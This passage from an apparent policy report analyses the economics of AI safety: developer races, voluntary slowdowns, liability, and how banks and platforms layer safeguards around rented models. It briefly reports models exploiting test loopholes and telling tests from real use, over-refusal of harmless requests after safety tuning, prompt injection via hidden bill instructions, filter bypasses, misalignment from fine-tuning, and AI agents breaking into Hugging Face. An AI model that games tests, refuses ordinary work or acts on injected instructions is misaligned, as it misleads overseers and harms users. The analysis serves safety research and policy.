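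Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026), her university's public policy school, that such firms "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins". This would explain why some executives warn of disaster and call for regulation while investing billions. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI forward, but it can make AGI safer when there are few firms and more dangerous when there are many. Restricting access to computing power could therefore make AGI less safe in a concentrated industry.

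### Deploying too early or waiting too long

When a firm releases a model, its rivals can learn from what happens. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) studies two firms that can each deploy immediately or test internally first and deploy in a second period. Internal testing may miss a safety problem, but deployment reveals whether a model is safe, and a firm can withdraw one that is not. The firms' models may share the same flaws because developers use similar methods. A firm that deploys first keeps more than half the market if its rival follows later.

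Their formulas give opposite results for two sets of invented figures. In both sets, the two firms' models are either both safe or both unsafe, with a 20% chance that they are unsafe. A sole seller of a safe model earns 1 per period. In the first case, testing catches every unsafe model, the early firm keeps 80% of the market, and the liability for an unsafe release is 5. In the second, testing catches 70% of unsafe models, the early firm keeps 60%, and the liability is 7. If both firms release an unsafe model together, they split the liability.

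| A firm's expected payoff | Reliable testing, large head start | Weaker testing, small head start |
|---|---|---|
| Both wait | 0.40 | 0.04 |
| Both deploy early | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| It deploys early alone | 0.44 | −0.12 |
| It waits while the other deploys | 0.16 | 0.32 |

When testing is reliable and the head start is large, a firm gets a higher payoff by deploying early, whatever its rival does. The result is a race in which both firms deploy early and receive 0.30 each, though they would get 0.40 each if both waited. When testing is weaker and the head start is small, a firm does better by waiting, whatever its rival does, because it can watch the other's launch and avoid the liability. Both firms therefore wait and receive 0.04 each, though they would get 0.10 each by deploying together. This is free-riding on a rival's experience, although it looks like caution from outside.

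In the general version, Choi and colleagues find that as risk rises, the firms go from racing to waiting too long, until the danger is so high that neither would deploy early even if they coordinated. "Too long" here means longer than is best for the firms' joint profit. If an unsafe model would do great harm to society, the public may be better off when both wait, whatever their motive. Choi and colleagues also assume that withdrawing a product stops the damage, which would not be true of a model that had already copied itself elsewhere.

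### When rivals slow down without government

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development of the most capable models so that safety research and institutions could catch up. Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk, who lead competing developers, soon voiced support. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) ask when two firms that care only about profit would slow down without being forced to.

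Each firm in the model can change its speed at any moment, from a stop to a maximum of 1. Safety knowledge advances at a fixed speed below 1. Once the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety knowledge, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. A firm's profit grows with its own capability and shrinks with its rival's. The firms can race, or they can pace, which means advancing no faster than safety knowledge does.

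In one of their examples, safety advances at half the maximum speed, so firms that pace themselves to it also move at half speed. A firm's profit grows at a rate of 2 from its own progress at full speed and shrinks at a rate of 1 from its rival's. If both race instead of pacing, each firm's profit grows faster by half of 2 − 1, or 0.5. When the effective risk of disaster, roughly the rate at which disaster threatens firms that race, is below 0.5, both firms find racing worth the danger and cannot sustain pacing. A firm that slows while its rival keeps racing gives up half of 2, or 1, in growth. When the risk is above 1, slowing is worth even that loss, so pacing is an equilibrium and constant racing no longer is.

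When the risk is between 0.5 and 1, either racing or pacing can last. Both firms prefer pacing, but a firm that slows down alone gains only if its rival responds. At a risk of 0.9, a firm slightly ahead of a rival that never slows gets about 0.345 by continuing to race and 0.340 by slowing until the rival catches up. Under pacing, the leader holds back while the other firm races to catch up, and the two then advance together. If safety is too far behind when they start, the leader would rather keep its lead and accept the danger.

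Pacing is harder when firms keep models hidden for some time before release, because a firm can break the arrangement and build a lead before its rival notices. In the middle range of risk, pacing then survives only if that period is short enough, which is why Fudenberg and Koh stress transparency about internal models.

The model covers racing but not free-riding, because it assumes that safety knowledge advances on its own and neither firm pays for it. In reality, somebody has to pay for much of it. In the model, faster progress in safety also makes pacing easier to sustain, so developers who leave safety research to each other also make the race harder to end.

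### Whether private motives are enough

Developers have reason to make some safety investments without an agreement, because they may fear paying damages, losing their reputation, or losing customers who want a reliable product. If these losses together equalled all the harm a developer's model might cause, the developer would have reason to prevent that harm whatever its rivals did, and there would be little free-riding.

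Companies do take some precautions that nobody requires. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) counts 12 companies that published or updated plans in 2025 for managing the risks of their most capable models. Several also added safeguards to new models after tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. Most victims of such a weapon would not be customers, so these companies were doing more than improving their product. But a published plan does not show how much a company spends on it, or whether the company would follow it if a rival were about to release first.

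Customers put little pressure on developers when the harm falls on third parties, as it did at Hugging Face. Even customers who care about safety need a way to tell a safe model from an unsafe one. According to Bengio and colleagues, reliable testing before release has become harder because more models can distinguish a test from real use and exploit loopholes in the test.

A company's reputation suffers only if people learn of the harm and blame that company for it. If an accident turns people against AI in general, every developer shares the loss, and reputation becomes part of the free-rider problem. Suppose five equal developers lose 10 in total. The careless one loses only 2, so its incentive to prevent the accident is again a fifth of what it should be.

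Liability can cover harm to third parties, but someone has to trace the harm to a developer and prove it. That is easier for a break-in at a named company than for fraud spread over thousands of victims. Bengio and colleagues report that criminals use AI for scams, blackmail and fake intimate images, but that there is limited systematic data on how often this happens and how much damage it does. For the largest disasters, liability is limited by what the developer can pay.

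Liability that gives a developer without rivals the right incentive would not necessarily stop a race. Choi and colleagues calculate this liability as D/(1 + C), where the developer's profit from a safe model is 1, the benefit to consumers is C and the total harm from an unsafe model is D. It is less than the full harm because the developer does not receive the full benefit either. With D = 10 and C = 1 it is 5, as in the first case of the deployment table, where both firms still deployed too early. Raising it above 6.4 would make each firm wait whatever the other did, but a developer without rivals would then sometimes hold back a model that society would be better off having. Choi and colleagues suggest reducing the advantage of moving first and making the firms' technologies less alike. Because governments have few means of doing either, Choi and colleagues conclude that direct regulation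 based on risk, such as the European Union's AI Act, may be justified.

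## What banks, platforms and other deployers do for themselves

A deployer can put its own safeguards around the model it rents without waiting for regulators or courts to change how developers behave. Bank supervisors expect banks to have such safeguards. These safeguards are the downstream adaptation, x, in the earlier notation. They differ in what they prevent and in how much of the work a deployer has to repeat when the developer replaces the model.

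### Eight kinds of safeguard

Besides capping payments, monitoring them and passing doubtful cases to staff, a bank can test before launch how its assistant handles bills with hidden instructions to pay a fraudster. It can also train the model further on examples from its own business and filter the model's inputs and outputs. It can arrange a second supplier in case the first fails, and buy insurance against losses the other measures don't prevent.

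| Safeguard | Harm it reduces | Whom it protects | Work that recurs when the model changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing for the intended use | Errors that the developer's general tests miss | The deployer's customers | Most of the tests |
| Further training | Mistakes in specialist tasks | The deployer's customers | The training and the tests that follow it |
| Filters on inputs and outputs | Hidden instructions, harmful text, leaks of private data | Customers, and sometimes outsiders | Adjusting what the filter blocks |
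| Limits on actions | The size of the loss from any error | Customers and the deployer | Little, unless the new model gets new powers |
| Human review | Serious errors in single cases | Customers, and sometimes outsiders | Retraining staff, on top of their wages |
| Monitoring | Errors that appear only in use | Later customers | Working out what normal behaviour now looks like |
| Fallback supplier | Loss of the service | Customers and the deployer | Tests of both models, whenever either changes |
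| Insurance | The financial loss, not the harm itself | The deployer and people with claims against it | Perhaps a new assessment by the insurer |

A cap on payments works the same way whichever model a bank uses. But a test result applies only to the model the bank tested, and a bank that replaces its model usually has to repeat any further training. In October 2026 the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) published examples of good and poor practice with AI. One firm had built a product around a single model and had to redesign the product when the developer retired that model, according to the National Law Review's *AI in UK Financial Services* (2026).

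Safeguards multiply each other's effect if they fail for different reasons. Suppose customers submit 1,000 fraudulent bills a year, the model obeys the hidden instruction in 10% of them, and each success costs the bank £2,000. The bank loses £200,000 a year. A filter that catches 80% of the bills cuts the loss to £40,000, and a cap of £250 on unconfirmed payments cuts it to £5,000. If an update then makes the model obey twice as often, the bank loses another £5,000 a year, compared with another £200,000 without the safeguards.

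This sum assumes that the bills that get through the filter are no more likely than the rest to fool the model, but clever instructions may fool both the filter and the model. If the model obeys the instructions in 40% of the 200 bills that the filter misses, the loss with both safeguards is £20,000 instead of £5,000. A bank that tests each safeguard separately will not notice the difference.

### A bank's rules and its supervisors

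US banks had regulatory guidance on models by 2011, long before they had chatbots. The three main US bank regulators replaced that guidance in April 2026. Under the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), banks should test a model before first using it, compare its output with what later happens, and have independent experts challenge it. The same principles apply to models from outside suppliers, even though the supplier may withhold the code, data or method.

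A footnote, however, excludes generative AI and AI agents from the guidance because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". The guidance therefore covers a bank's credit-scoring formula but not an assistant built on a rented language model. The regulators say only that the bank's own risk management should determine the controls for such an assistant. The guidance is not enforceable, although supervisors can still act against unsafe practices, and it mainly concerns banks with more than $30 billion in assets. According to KPMG's *Model risk management revised interagency guidance*, the agencies plan to ask the industry for information about generative and agentic AI.

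In the European Union, the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has governed banks' dealings with technology suppliers since January 2025. It requires banks to keep a register of their contracts with these suppliers, to include certain terms in those contracts, and to have exit plans for services that support critical functions. A rented model that supports such a function falls under these rules whether or not anyone calls it AI. The EU's AI Act will add duties for banks that use AI to judge people's creditworthiness, but as of late 2026 those duties do not yet apply.

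British regulators have so far chosen to apply existing rules to AI. The Bank of England's statement on model risk, SS1/23, applies to banks permitted to calculate their capital requirements with their own models. Separate rules on operational resilience require a bank to identify its important services, decide how much disruption to each is tolerable, and stay within that limit. Customers can still use the rest of the app if a budgeting assistant fails for a day, but a bank may have to stop payments if the model that screens them for fraud fails, so it needs a replacement ready. An older set of fixed rules, rather than another AI model, might be enough for a day.

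The Bank of England's *Summary of AI roundtables* (2026) describes discussions with banks and insurers in late 2025. Several participants said that traditional validation, which depends on understanding how a model turns inputs into outputs, would not be sustainable as generative AI spread. They wanted more emphasis on testing, monitoring and limits on what the whole system can do, all of which a bank can apply without seeing inside the model.

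The FCA holds firms responsible for AI services they buy from others. It criticised firms that relied on suppliers' assurances without testing them, and praised one that had designed its service not to depend on a single provider. It also recommends that firms consider cyber insurance, according to Mondaq's *UK FCA Guidance On AI In Financial Services* (2026). Insurance may cover less than a bank expects. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, an opinion piece, cites a Gallagher Re and MIT report that found US lawsuits related to generative AI grew by 978% between 2021 and 2025, while standard policies left significant gaps. The percentage is so large partly because there must have been few such suits in 2021.

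### When many banks depend on the same model

Suppose each of ten banks loses its AI service on one day in 100. If they use ten unrelated models, they will almost never all lose it on the same day, but if they share one model, every outage will affect all ten at once. Each bank has the same number of bad days either way, so it has little reason of its own to avoid the supplier everyone else uses. The extra danger falls on the financial system, so variety among suppliers is also something of a public good.

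Supervisors have warned about this danger repeatedly. In 2024, the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial authorities internationally, identified dependence on a few suppliers as a key vulnerability. Regulation Tomorrow's *FSB issues fourth AI report* (2025) describes its later work on how authorities could monitor that dependence. The Bank for International Settlements, which is owned by central banks, warned in its 2024 annual economic report that firms using similar algorithms might all react the same way under stress. According to EconoTimes' *ECB finds shared AI providers pose risks to financial stability* (2026), research published by the European Central Bank found that institutions can share a risk even when they use AI for different tasks.

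In June 2026 the Financial Stability Board (2026) proposed 12 sound practices for financial institutions that adopt AI. One concerns outside suppliers and covers performance, transparency, data quality, concentration and business continuity, as Linklaters' *FSB seeks input on sound practices for responsible AI adoption* explains. The FSB does not intend the list to be an international standard.

The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published on 26 November, says that frontier AI is making cyber and operational risks more prominent and linking firms more closely through shared technologies and providers. Milliken and Seers report in *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* that the Bank also concluded from recent outages at Microsoft's and Google's cloud services that financial institutions should avoid relying on a single provider of critical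 software.

A second supplier helps most when its failures are unrelated to the first one's. Two independent services that each fail on one day in 100 fail together on one day in 10,000, but two models running on the same cloud can fail together whenever the cloud does. The second supplier also needs enough spare computing power to take on everyone who switches at once. Members of a Bank of England advisory group said that concentrated computing capacity could limit firms' ability to respond when a widely used AI service fails (*Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes*, 2026). The credit-rating agency Moody's adds that dominant suppliers could raise their prices. Eastern Eye's *Why Moody's is warning banks not to become too dependent on AI* lists open-source models and partnerships with several providers among the ways to reduce the dependence.

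Regulators can also supervise the suppliers directly. Since 13 July 2026, British authorities have overseen four "critical third parties": Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle (FCA, *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury*, 2026). The list does not include OpenAI or Anthropic. HM Treasury's *UK financial system strengthened with new safeguards for major technology providers* says that further designations are possible, and that oversight covers only systemic services to the financial sector. Oversight would probably cover an outage in the cloud service through which Starling uses Gemini, but not Google's general decisions about how to train Gemini.

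### A platform with millions of users

An online marketplace that rents a model to answer buyers' questions and write sellers' listings has fewer detailed rules to follow than a bank. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority updated its guidance on customer-facing AI agents in October 2026. According to Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026), businesses should tell customers that they are dealing with AI where this could affect their decisions, train and test the agent to respect consumer rights, keep regular human oversight and fix problems promptly. As in banking, the business remains responsible when it uses an outside supplier. DORA also requires banks to prepare exit plans for suppliers that support critical functions, but general consumer law does not require this of the marketplace.

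The EU's Digital Services Act also requires platforms with more than 45 million users in the EU to assess and reduce systemic risks, such as the spread of illegal content. The platforms largely decide how to do this themselves, and the consequences of false alarms influence their choices.

Suppose users send the marketplace's assistant 10 million messages a day, and one in 10,000 asks for help with something harmful, such as a fraudulent listing. A filter catches 95% of these and wrongly flags 0.4% of the harmless messages. Each day it catches 950 of the 1,000 harmful messages and flags about 40,000 harmless ones. If staff take two minutes to check each flagged message, the marketplace needs about 170 reviewers working eight-hour days, and only one in 43 of the messages they check is harmful. If the filter blocks flagged messages without review, it turns away about 40,000 legitimate requests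 a day.

If a bank's assistant received 50,000 messages a day, the same filter would flag about 205, which one person could check. The bank can also restrict the assistant to accounts and payments, which leaves fewer messages to filter. The marketplace, however, wants its users to write about almost anything they might sell. It has some reason to loosen the filter, because it pays for the reviewers and loses the annoyed customers, while much of the benefit of stopping a fraudulent listing may go to people who would have seen a copy of it elsewhere.

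### Evidence on cost and effect

The best recent survey of what deployers do comes from British finance. The Bank of England and the FCA received responses from 196 firms in 2026, of which 86% used AI. Most of the detailed results describe only the 105 firms that completed the full survey, not the whole sector. Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026) reports that outside suppliers provided 39% of the AI systems and 53% of those the firms considered most important. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) found that outside suppliers accounted for a third of all AI uses. Financial Institutions News' *BoE and FCA report on AI in financial services* reports that the three largest model suppliers accounted for 54% of the reported relationships, compared with 44% in 2024. The set of firms and some of the questions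 changed, so the two years are only roughly comparable.

Limits on what AI may do appear to be common. Of the firms that completed the full survey, 80% had deployed agents but only 2% had given any of them broad autonomy. Most agents recommended an action and left the decision to a person. Firms widely reported human approval and reviews of suppliers before deployment, but fewer reported continued monitoring or periodic review afterwards. This is a weakness because suppliers can update the technology at short notice. Few firms had tested their exit plans.

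These figures count safeguards but don't measure how much firms spend on them or how well they work. Experiments are more informative about effectiveness. Mrinank Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic tested filters on the inputs and outputs of the company's Claude 3.5 Sonnet model in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), using 10,000 machine-written attempts to get forbidden help. The filters cut the share of attempts that succeeded from 86% to 4.4%. They also refused an additional 0.38% of ordinary requests and raised computing costs by 23.7%.

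That is a large improvement for a moderate overhead, but the developer built the filters for a narrow set of dangers and tested them on its own model. A deployer with a smaller team may not do as well. In a public contest soon afterwards, four of 339 participants got past the filters at all eight levels, so determined people can do better than the automated test suggests.

Further training can make a model less safe even when the deployer doesn't intend it. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* (2023), Xiangyu Qi and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 2 on ordinary collections of instructions and answers, and both models became more willing to comply with harmful requests. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with security flaws. On selected questions unrelated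 to programming, the resulting model gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time, while the original never did. The effect disappeared when the requests in the training examples said that the insecure code was for a class on security.

Further training can also make a model safer if the data includes safety examples. In *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* (2023), Federico Bianchi and colleagues made models based on Llama substantially safer by adding a few hundred such examples, about 3% of the training data. Adding too many made the models refuse harmless requests that resembled dangerous ones. All the models in these experiments are now old, so the percentages may not apply to current ones. The results still give a bank reason to repeat its safety tests after any further training, including tests on subjects unrelated to banking.

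### What deployers cannot do

A deployer has to judge a supplier's model mainly from the outside. In the British survey, 77% of firms relied on deep technical understanding for systems they had built, but only 24% did so for systems from suppliers. For the most important supplied systems, 81% relied on the supplier's assurances and on contracts. A bank may get compensation under a contract after a failure, but it cannot learn from the contract whether training left a fault in the model.

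Testing finds common faults much more easily than rare ones. If a fault appears in one conversation in 10,000, a bank that runs 1,000 test conversations has a 90% chance of missing it. Once the assistant handles 50,000 conversations a day, the fault will appear in about five of them. More tests would help, but a bank can test only the situations its staff think of, and it has no access to the training records that might point to others.

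Much of the cost is also fixed. Suppose it costs £150,000 to test and adjust an assistant after each update, and the developer updates the model four times a year. The yearly cost of £600,000 is 12p per customer for a bank with 5 million customers, and £30 for a lender with 20,000. The FCA says that smaller firms can manage AI well with targeted controls in proportion to their size. A small lender can save money by giving its assistant fewer powers, for example by setting a low payment limit, which costs it no more than it would cost a large bank. But equally thorough testing costs a small lender more per customer, so it depends more on what the developer has already done.

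Even with unlimited spending, a deployer could protect only the people its own service can affect. A bank can stop its assistant from writing a letter for a fraudster, but the fraudster can use another service built on the same model and send the letter to the bank's customers. Some harm also happens before deployers have the model. For example, when OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, no bank or platform had a filter, payment cap or employee in a position to stop them.

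## How deployers' safeguards change a developer's investment

A safer model saves deployers some of the work of protecting themselves, and the developer may be able to charge them for that. But if deployers will protect themselves anyway, or the law requires them to, the developer may invest less in safety. Which effect is larger depends on how the developer earns its money, who is liable when something goes wrong, and which companies the safety rules cover. Two game-theoretic models of the supply chain give conflicting results for a common rule, a minimum safety standard for deployers.

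### Four stages

Tsoy's model has one developer and several identical deployers. The developer first decides how much safety work to put into its AI model, then negotiates a fee with each deployer separately. Each deployer then decides how much safety work to add, and finally the deployers compete for customers. All of them want profit, and the developer can predict the later stages when it decides how much safety work to do.

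Here u is the developer's safety work and v is the work a single deployer adds. Both are measured in units of safety training, such as examples collected and used, while s and x covered safety effort of every kind. A deployer's own data are more effective for its service, so Tsoy counts the developer's contribution as u^ρ, where ρ lies between 0 and 1 and measures how well upstream work transfers. With ρ = 0.5, 25 units from the developer count as much as 5 of a deployer's own, but every deployer gets them. The final safety of a deployer's service is F = v + u^ρ.

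Errors cost a deployer money in lost reputation and penalties. These losses fall as F rises, but each further unit of safety saves less than the one before, a pattern Tsoy takes from research on how models improve with more data. The deployer stops adding when the next unit would cost more than it saves. Call that level v₀. If the developer has already supplied part of it, the deployer adds only the rest:

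v = max(0, v₀ − u^ρ)

Upstream work therefore crowds out downstream work, meaning that deployers do less when the developer does more. Here the crowding out is complete, so as long as deployers add anything themselves, final safety stays at v₀ whatever the developer does.

In the main version of the model, the developer pays nothing when a deployer's service goes wrong. It invests only because an AI model that needs less extra work is worth more to deployers, and the developer captures a share of that extra value, φ, through its fee. If φ is 0.5 and a better AI model saves a bank £100,000, the bank's fee rises by £50,000.

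### Ten banks doing the same work

Suppose ten banks use the model. Each bank loses 100/F to errors, and a unit of safety work costs 1 whoever does it. At F = 10, one more unit would save a bank about 1, equal to its cost, so v₀ = 10. Let ρ and φ both be 0.5, and let the banks pay a subscription, which is a fixed sum on top of the cost of running the model.

The developer's u units of work save each bank √u units of its own work, or 10√u across all ten banks. The developer receives half of this, 5√u. An extra unit of work adds 2.5/√u to the developer's income and 1 to its costs, so it stops at √u = 2.5, or u = 6.25. Each bank then adds 7.5 units of its own.

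If the developer counted the whole saving of 10√u, it would continue until √u = 5, so it would do 25 units and each bank would add 5. Final safety is 10 in both cases. The model starts with one unit of safety that costs nothing extra, so the developer and the banks together spend 5.25 + 75 = 80.25 when the developer counts only part of the saving, and 24 + 50 = 74 when it counts all of it. The extra 6.25 pays for duplicated work, because ten banks each teach the model what the developer could have taught it once.

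The banks would gain by paying the developer to do more. If it did 25 units, each bank would save 2.5, pay half of that in a higher fee and keep 1.25, for a total gain of 12.5 across the ten banks. The developer would collect 12.5 more in fees but spend 18.75 more on training, so it would lose 6.25. The banks could cover that loss together and still be better off. But no bank would cover it alone for a gain of 1.25, and each bank negotiates only after the developer has finished the work. Tsoy calls this a collective-action problem. The deployers are the free-riders here, because each would like the others to pay for a better model.

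The type of fee also affects the developer's effort. Many developers charge by the token, a small piece of text that the model reads or writes. A higher token price raises a bank's cost of serving each customer, and the bank loses some customers to its rivals. In Tsoy's model, similarity between the banks' services runs from 0 to 1. If it is 0.5, every £1 the developer collects through token prices costs a bank about £1.23, so banks agree to pay less for a given improvement. The developer's effort falls from 6.25 units to about 4.1, and the banks make up the difference with their own effort.

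So far the banks' target has been fixed at 10. Banks that made every decision together to maximize their joint profit would choose a lower target, because part of what a bank gains from a safer assistant comes from taking customers from other banks, which does not benefit the group. With the same similarity of 0.5, their joint target would be 5, and the developer's 25 units would meet it without any work by the banks. If customers' benefit from the services counts too, the best target is about 9.7. Competition between deployers can therefore push safety well above what the industry would choose collectively and close to what is best for the industry and its customers together. This calculation leaves out any harm the companies do not pay for.

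### When the developer's effort sets final safety

With more deployers, the developer collects from more of them for the same safety work, so it does more of that work. Eventually it does so much that the deployers have no safeguards worth adding. In the table, each new bank brings its own customers, so v₀ stays at 10.

| Number of banks | Developer's work, u | Each bank's work, v | Final safety |
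|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6.25 | 7.5 | 10 |
| 20 | 25 | 5 | 10 |
| 40 | 100 | 0 | 10 |
| 320 | 400 | 0 | 20 |

More upstream work reduces errors when there are more than 40 banks but only saves the banks effort when there are fewer, so the same policy can have different effects in small and large markets. If a government paid half of the developer's training costs, a developer with ten banks would raise its work from 6.25 units to 25, but final safety would stay at 10. With 320 banks, the same subsidy would raise final safety from 20 to about 25.

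If the additional banks compete for the same customers, each earns less and has less reason to invest. With similarity still at 0.5, increasing the number of banks from 10 to 20 lowers final safety from 10 to 7.7. Final safety is lowest, at about 6.7, with 27 banks. The developer then takes over all the safety work, and final safety rises to about 7.0 with 80 banks.

Tsoy's main results assume identical deployers, but an appendix lets them differ. Suppose five of the ten banks are small lenders that would aim for a safety level of only 2, perhaps because they have few customers over whom to spread the cost. The developer then does about 5 units of safety work, which brings each deployer to a level of 2.2. The small lenders add nothing, while the large banks raise their own level to 10. The small lenders' customers therefore depend entirely on the developer's effort, which makes no difference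 to the final safety of the large banks' services.

### How a weak standard can lower safety

Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, study what happens when a regulator sets a minimum level of safety, or floor, for the developer's model, the deployer's product or both. The developer then chooses how safe to make the model, and the deployer can make it safer. The two divide the revenue in fixed proportions. If either would lose money, there is no product. The paper has since appeared in *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*.

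Their first example is easier to follow if safety is measured in points. Each point of final safety brings in revenue of 1, which the two companies split equally. Raising safety by a given number of points costs that number squared, divided by 100. The developer gets 0.5 for each point, so it stops at 25, where the next point would also cost 0.5. The deployer makes the same calculation and adds 25 more. Final safety is 50, and each company receives 25, spends 6.25 and keeps 18.75.

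Now suppose the regulator requires the deployer's product to reach 40, which is below the 50 it already reaches. The developer can now do nothing and leave the deployer to climb from 0 to 40. The deployer accepts because it receives 20 and spends 16, which leaves it with 4. The developer receives 20 without spending anything, which is better than 18.75. Final safety therefore falls from 50 to 40.

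Without the floor, this cut would have hurt the developer, because the deployer would have added its usual 25 points and the developer's share of the revenue would have been only 12.5. With the floor, the deployer must make up much of the difference at its own expense. Laufer and colleagues compare the developer's work to a base camp on a mountain, which can be set lower if the law says how high the climber must go.

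Any floor between 37.5 and 50 lowers safety in this example. With a lower floor, the developer would receive too little revenue to make cutting its own investment worthwhile. When safety is the only attribute and each company receives part of the revenue, some range of floors below the original level always lowers safety. The range is wider when the developer's share is larger, running from 45 to 50 if the developer receives 20% of the revenue and from about 30 to 50 if it receives 80%. A larger share makes the developer invest more without regulation, but also gives it more to gain from the deployer's forced effort.

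A floor above 50 raises safety, but the deployer pays for nearly all of it. At a floor of 60, the developer contributes about 5 points and the deployer about 55, which uses up the deployer's entire profit.

In the full model, both companies can also invest in performance. Laufer and colleagues prove that weak floors can still backfire if the unregulated market rewards some investment in both safety and performance. This holds even when better performance makes safety more expensive, up to a limit.

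In Fast Company Middle East's *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?*, Laufer compares AI safety to food safety. If restaurants must inspect every ingredient and suppliers have no duties, suppliers may relax their own checks. He adds that the model does not measure the effect of any existing law.

### Why the two models disagree

In Tsoy's model, a floor at or below the level that deployers already reach changes nothing, and a higher one never reduces the developer's effort. Tsoy attributes the difference from Laufer and colleagues' results to their simple cost curves and lack of explicit competition and bargaining. The costs do differ. Tsoy's deployers aim for a target level and do less when the developer's model is better, while the deployer in the points example adds 25 points wherever the developer stops, unless a floor forces it to add more.

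The decisive difference, however, seems to be when the companies bargain and what they bargain over. In the first version of Laufer and colleagues' paper, the companies negotiated before the developer invested, and only over how to split revenue. The deployer then paid its own safety costs. When the developer cuts its work from 25 to 0 under the floor of 40, the deployer's costs rise from 6.25 to 16, and the developer bears none of the increase. Tsoy's developer negotiates after it has done its work, over what remains once the deployer has paid for its safeguards, so it gets a lower fee if it leaves more work to the deployer.

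To check this in the points example, suppose the two companies use Tsoy's contract and agree, after the developer has invested, on a fixed fee worth half the deployer's gain. The deployer now keeps all the revenue from each extra point, so it adds 50 points instead of 25. The developer still adds 25, and final safety is 75. After its costs, the deployer has 75 − 25 = 50 to share. The developer receives 25 and keeps 18.75 after its own costs. If the regulator sets a floor of 70 and the developer does nothing, the deployer must spend 49 to reach the floor and earns 70, which leaves 21 to share. The developer would then get only 10.5, less than 18.75, so it does not cut its work.

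The result does not depend on these numbers. A floor that the deployer already meets does not change the shared gain if the developer keeps its original level of investment. If the developer invests less, the floor may reduce that gain but cannot increase it. A cut in investment that was unprofitable for the developer without the floor is therefore still unprofitable with it.

Which model fits better depends on the contract. A large bank that negotiates its own terms may be able to demand a lower price for a model that needs expensive safeguards. A small lender that pays the list price probably cannot, so its position is closer to the one Laufer and colleagues describe. A floor that covers only banks also gives a developer less reason to weaken a model if it sells the same model to many industries. Neither paper uses data to estimate how developers respond to rules for deployers, so backfiring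 is a possibility that regulators should check for, not an observed effect.

### Rules for one layer or both

The table shows the points example, with revenue split equally, under four sets of rules.

| Minimum required | Developer adds | Deployer adds | Final safety | Developer's profit | Deployer's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25 | 25 | 50 | 18.75 | 18.75 |
| 40 for the product | 0 | 40 | 40 | 20 | 4 |
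| 50 for the model | 50 | 25 | 75 | 12.5 | 31.25 |
| 50 for the model, 100 for the product | 50 | 50 | 100 | 25 | 25 |

Under the last set of rules, safety doubles and both companies earn more. They could not reach this result by an informal promise, because once the developer had supplied 50, the deployer would add only 25. The deployer would then earn 31.25 instead of 25, and the developer would be left with 12.5. Laufer and colleagues call regulation a commitment device because the rules make each company's contribution certain. Since both companies earn more under the rules, developers and deployers also have a selfish reason to ask for regulation.

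However, floors only improve safety if they are set at the right levels. With floors of 5 for the model and 45 for the product, the developer contributes 5 points and final safety is 45, below the unregulated level. Laufer and colleagues find that rules covering both layers can reduce safety in this way, but rules covering only the developer cannot. If the floors are too high, the companies abandon the product.

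Tsoy's ten banks illustrate a different reason for regulating both layers. If the regulator requires 25 units from the developer, the banks cut their own work from 7.5 to 5. The total cost falls to 74, but safety stays at 10. If the regulator instead requires each bank's service to reach a safety level of 12, the banks do all the extra work and the total cost rises to 100.25. Imposing both requirements achieves the same level for 94. Reaching 12 through the developer alone would take 144 units and cost 143, because general training is a poor substitute for each bank's own. Regulating both layers is the cheapest of these ways to reach 12, even though neither the developer nor the banks are exploiting the other.

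Both models assume perfect enforcement, and both set a minimum safety level for the deployer's finished product. Regulators can also require particular safeguards regardless of the AI model's quality, such as human approval of large payments. Suppose the deployer in the points example must add at least 40 points of its own. The developer would still lose revenue by doing less, just as it would without regulation, so it still contributes 25 points, and final safety is 65. If the regulator instead required the product to reach 65, the developer would contribute only 8 points and the deployer would have to add 57. Requiring specific safeguards makes it harder for the developer to shift safety work to the deployer, although the deployer may then have to pay for safeguards that a better model would have made unnecessary.

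### Earning from safety or paying for harm

A developer that earns more for a safer model benefits when deployers respond by reducing their own safeguards, because it can charge them for the effort they save. If its reward for safety is instead a smaller bill for damages, weaker safeguards reduce that reward.

Suppose the developer with ten banks receives a flat fee that does not depend on safety, but must pay for harm that remains after the banks' safeguards. Its total liability is 1,000/F, where F is final safety. With only the free unit of safety in the model, each bank adds 9 and final safety is 10, so the developer pays 100. If the banks kept adding 9 regardless of what the developer did, it would provide about 11 units of safety. That would cost it 10 and reduce its liability from 100 to about 81.

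But as the model improves, each bank adds less than 9, and final safety stays at 10. The developer would spend 10 on improvements and still owe 100, so it does nothing beyond the free unit. In the same market, the developer with a capture share of 0.5 did 6.25 units. Liability for the remaining harm gives the developer a reason to act only if its improvements make the final product safer. That happens when deployers have no safeguards left to cut, or when a contract or regulator stops them from cutting.

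In an appendix on liability, Tsoy assumes that such contracts are possible. The developer now has a reason to insist on some safety work by deployers, so it negotiates over their effort as well as the fee. New liability then has the same effect as larger losses for the deployer. If the developer and a bank together stand to lose 144/F instead of 100/F, they aim for a safety level of 12 instead of 10. The banks do the extra work as long as they are still adding safeguards. Liability also makes the business less profitable, which can reduce overall safety investment if further training can prevent little of the harm.

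According to the appendix, if the law only moves existing liability from deployers to the developer, neither safety nor anyone's profit changes. The developer raises its fees enough to cover the damages. This result depends on the developer being able to write the deployer's safeguards into the contract and check them, so whom the law holds responsible may matter when the developer can't do so.

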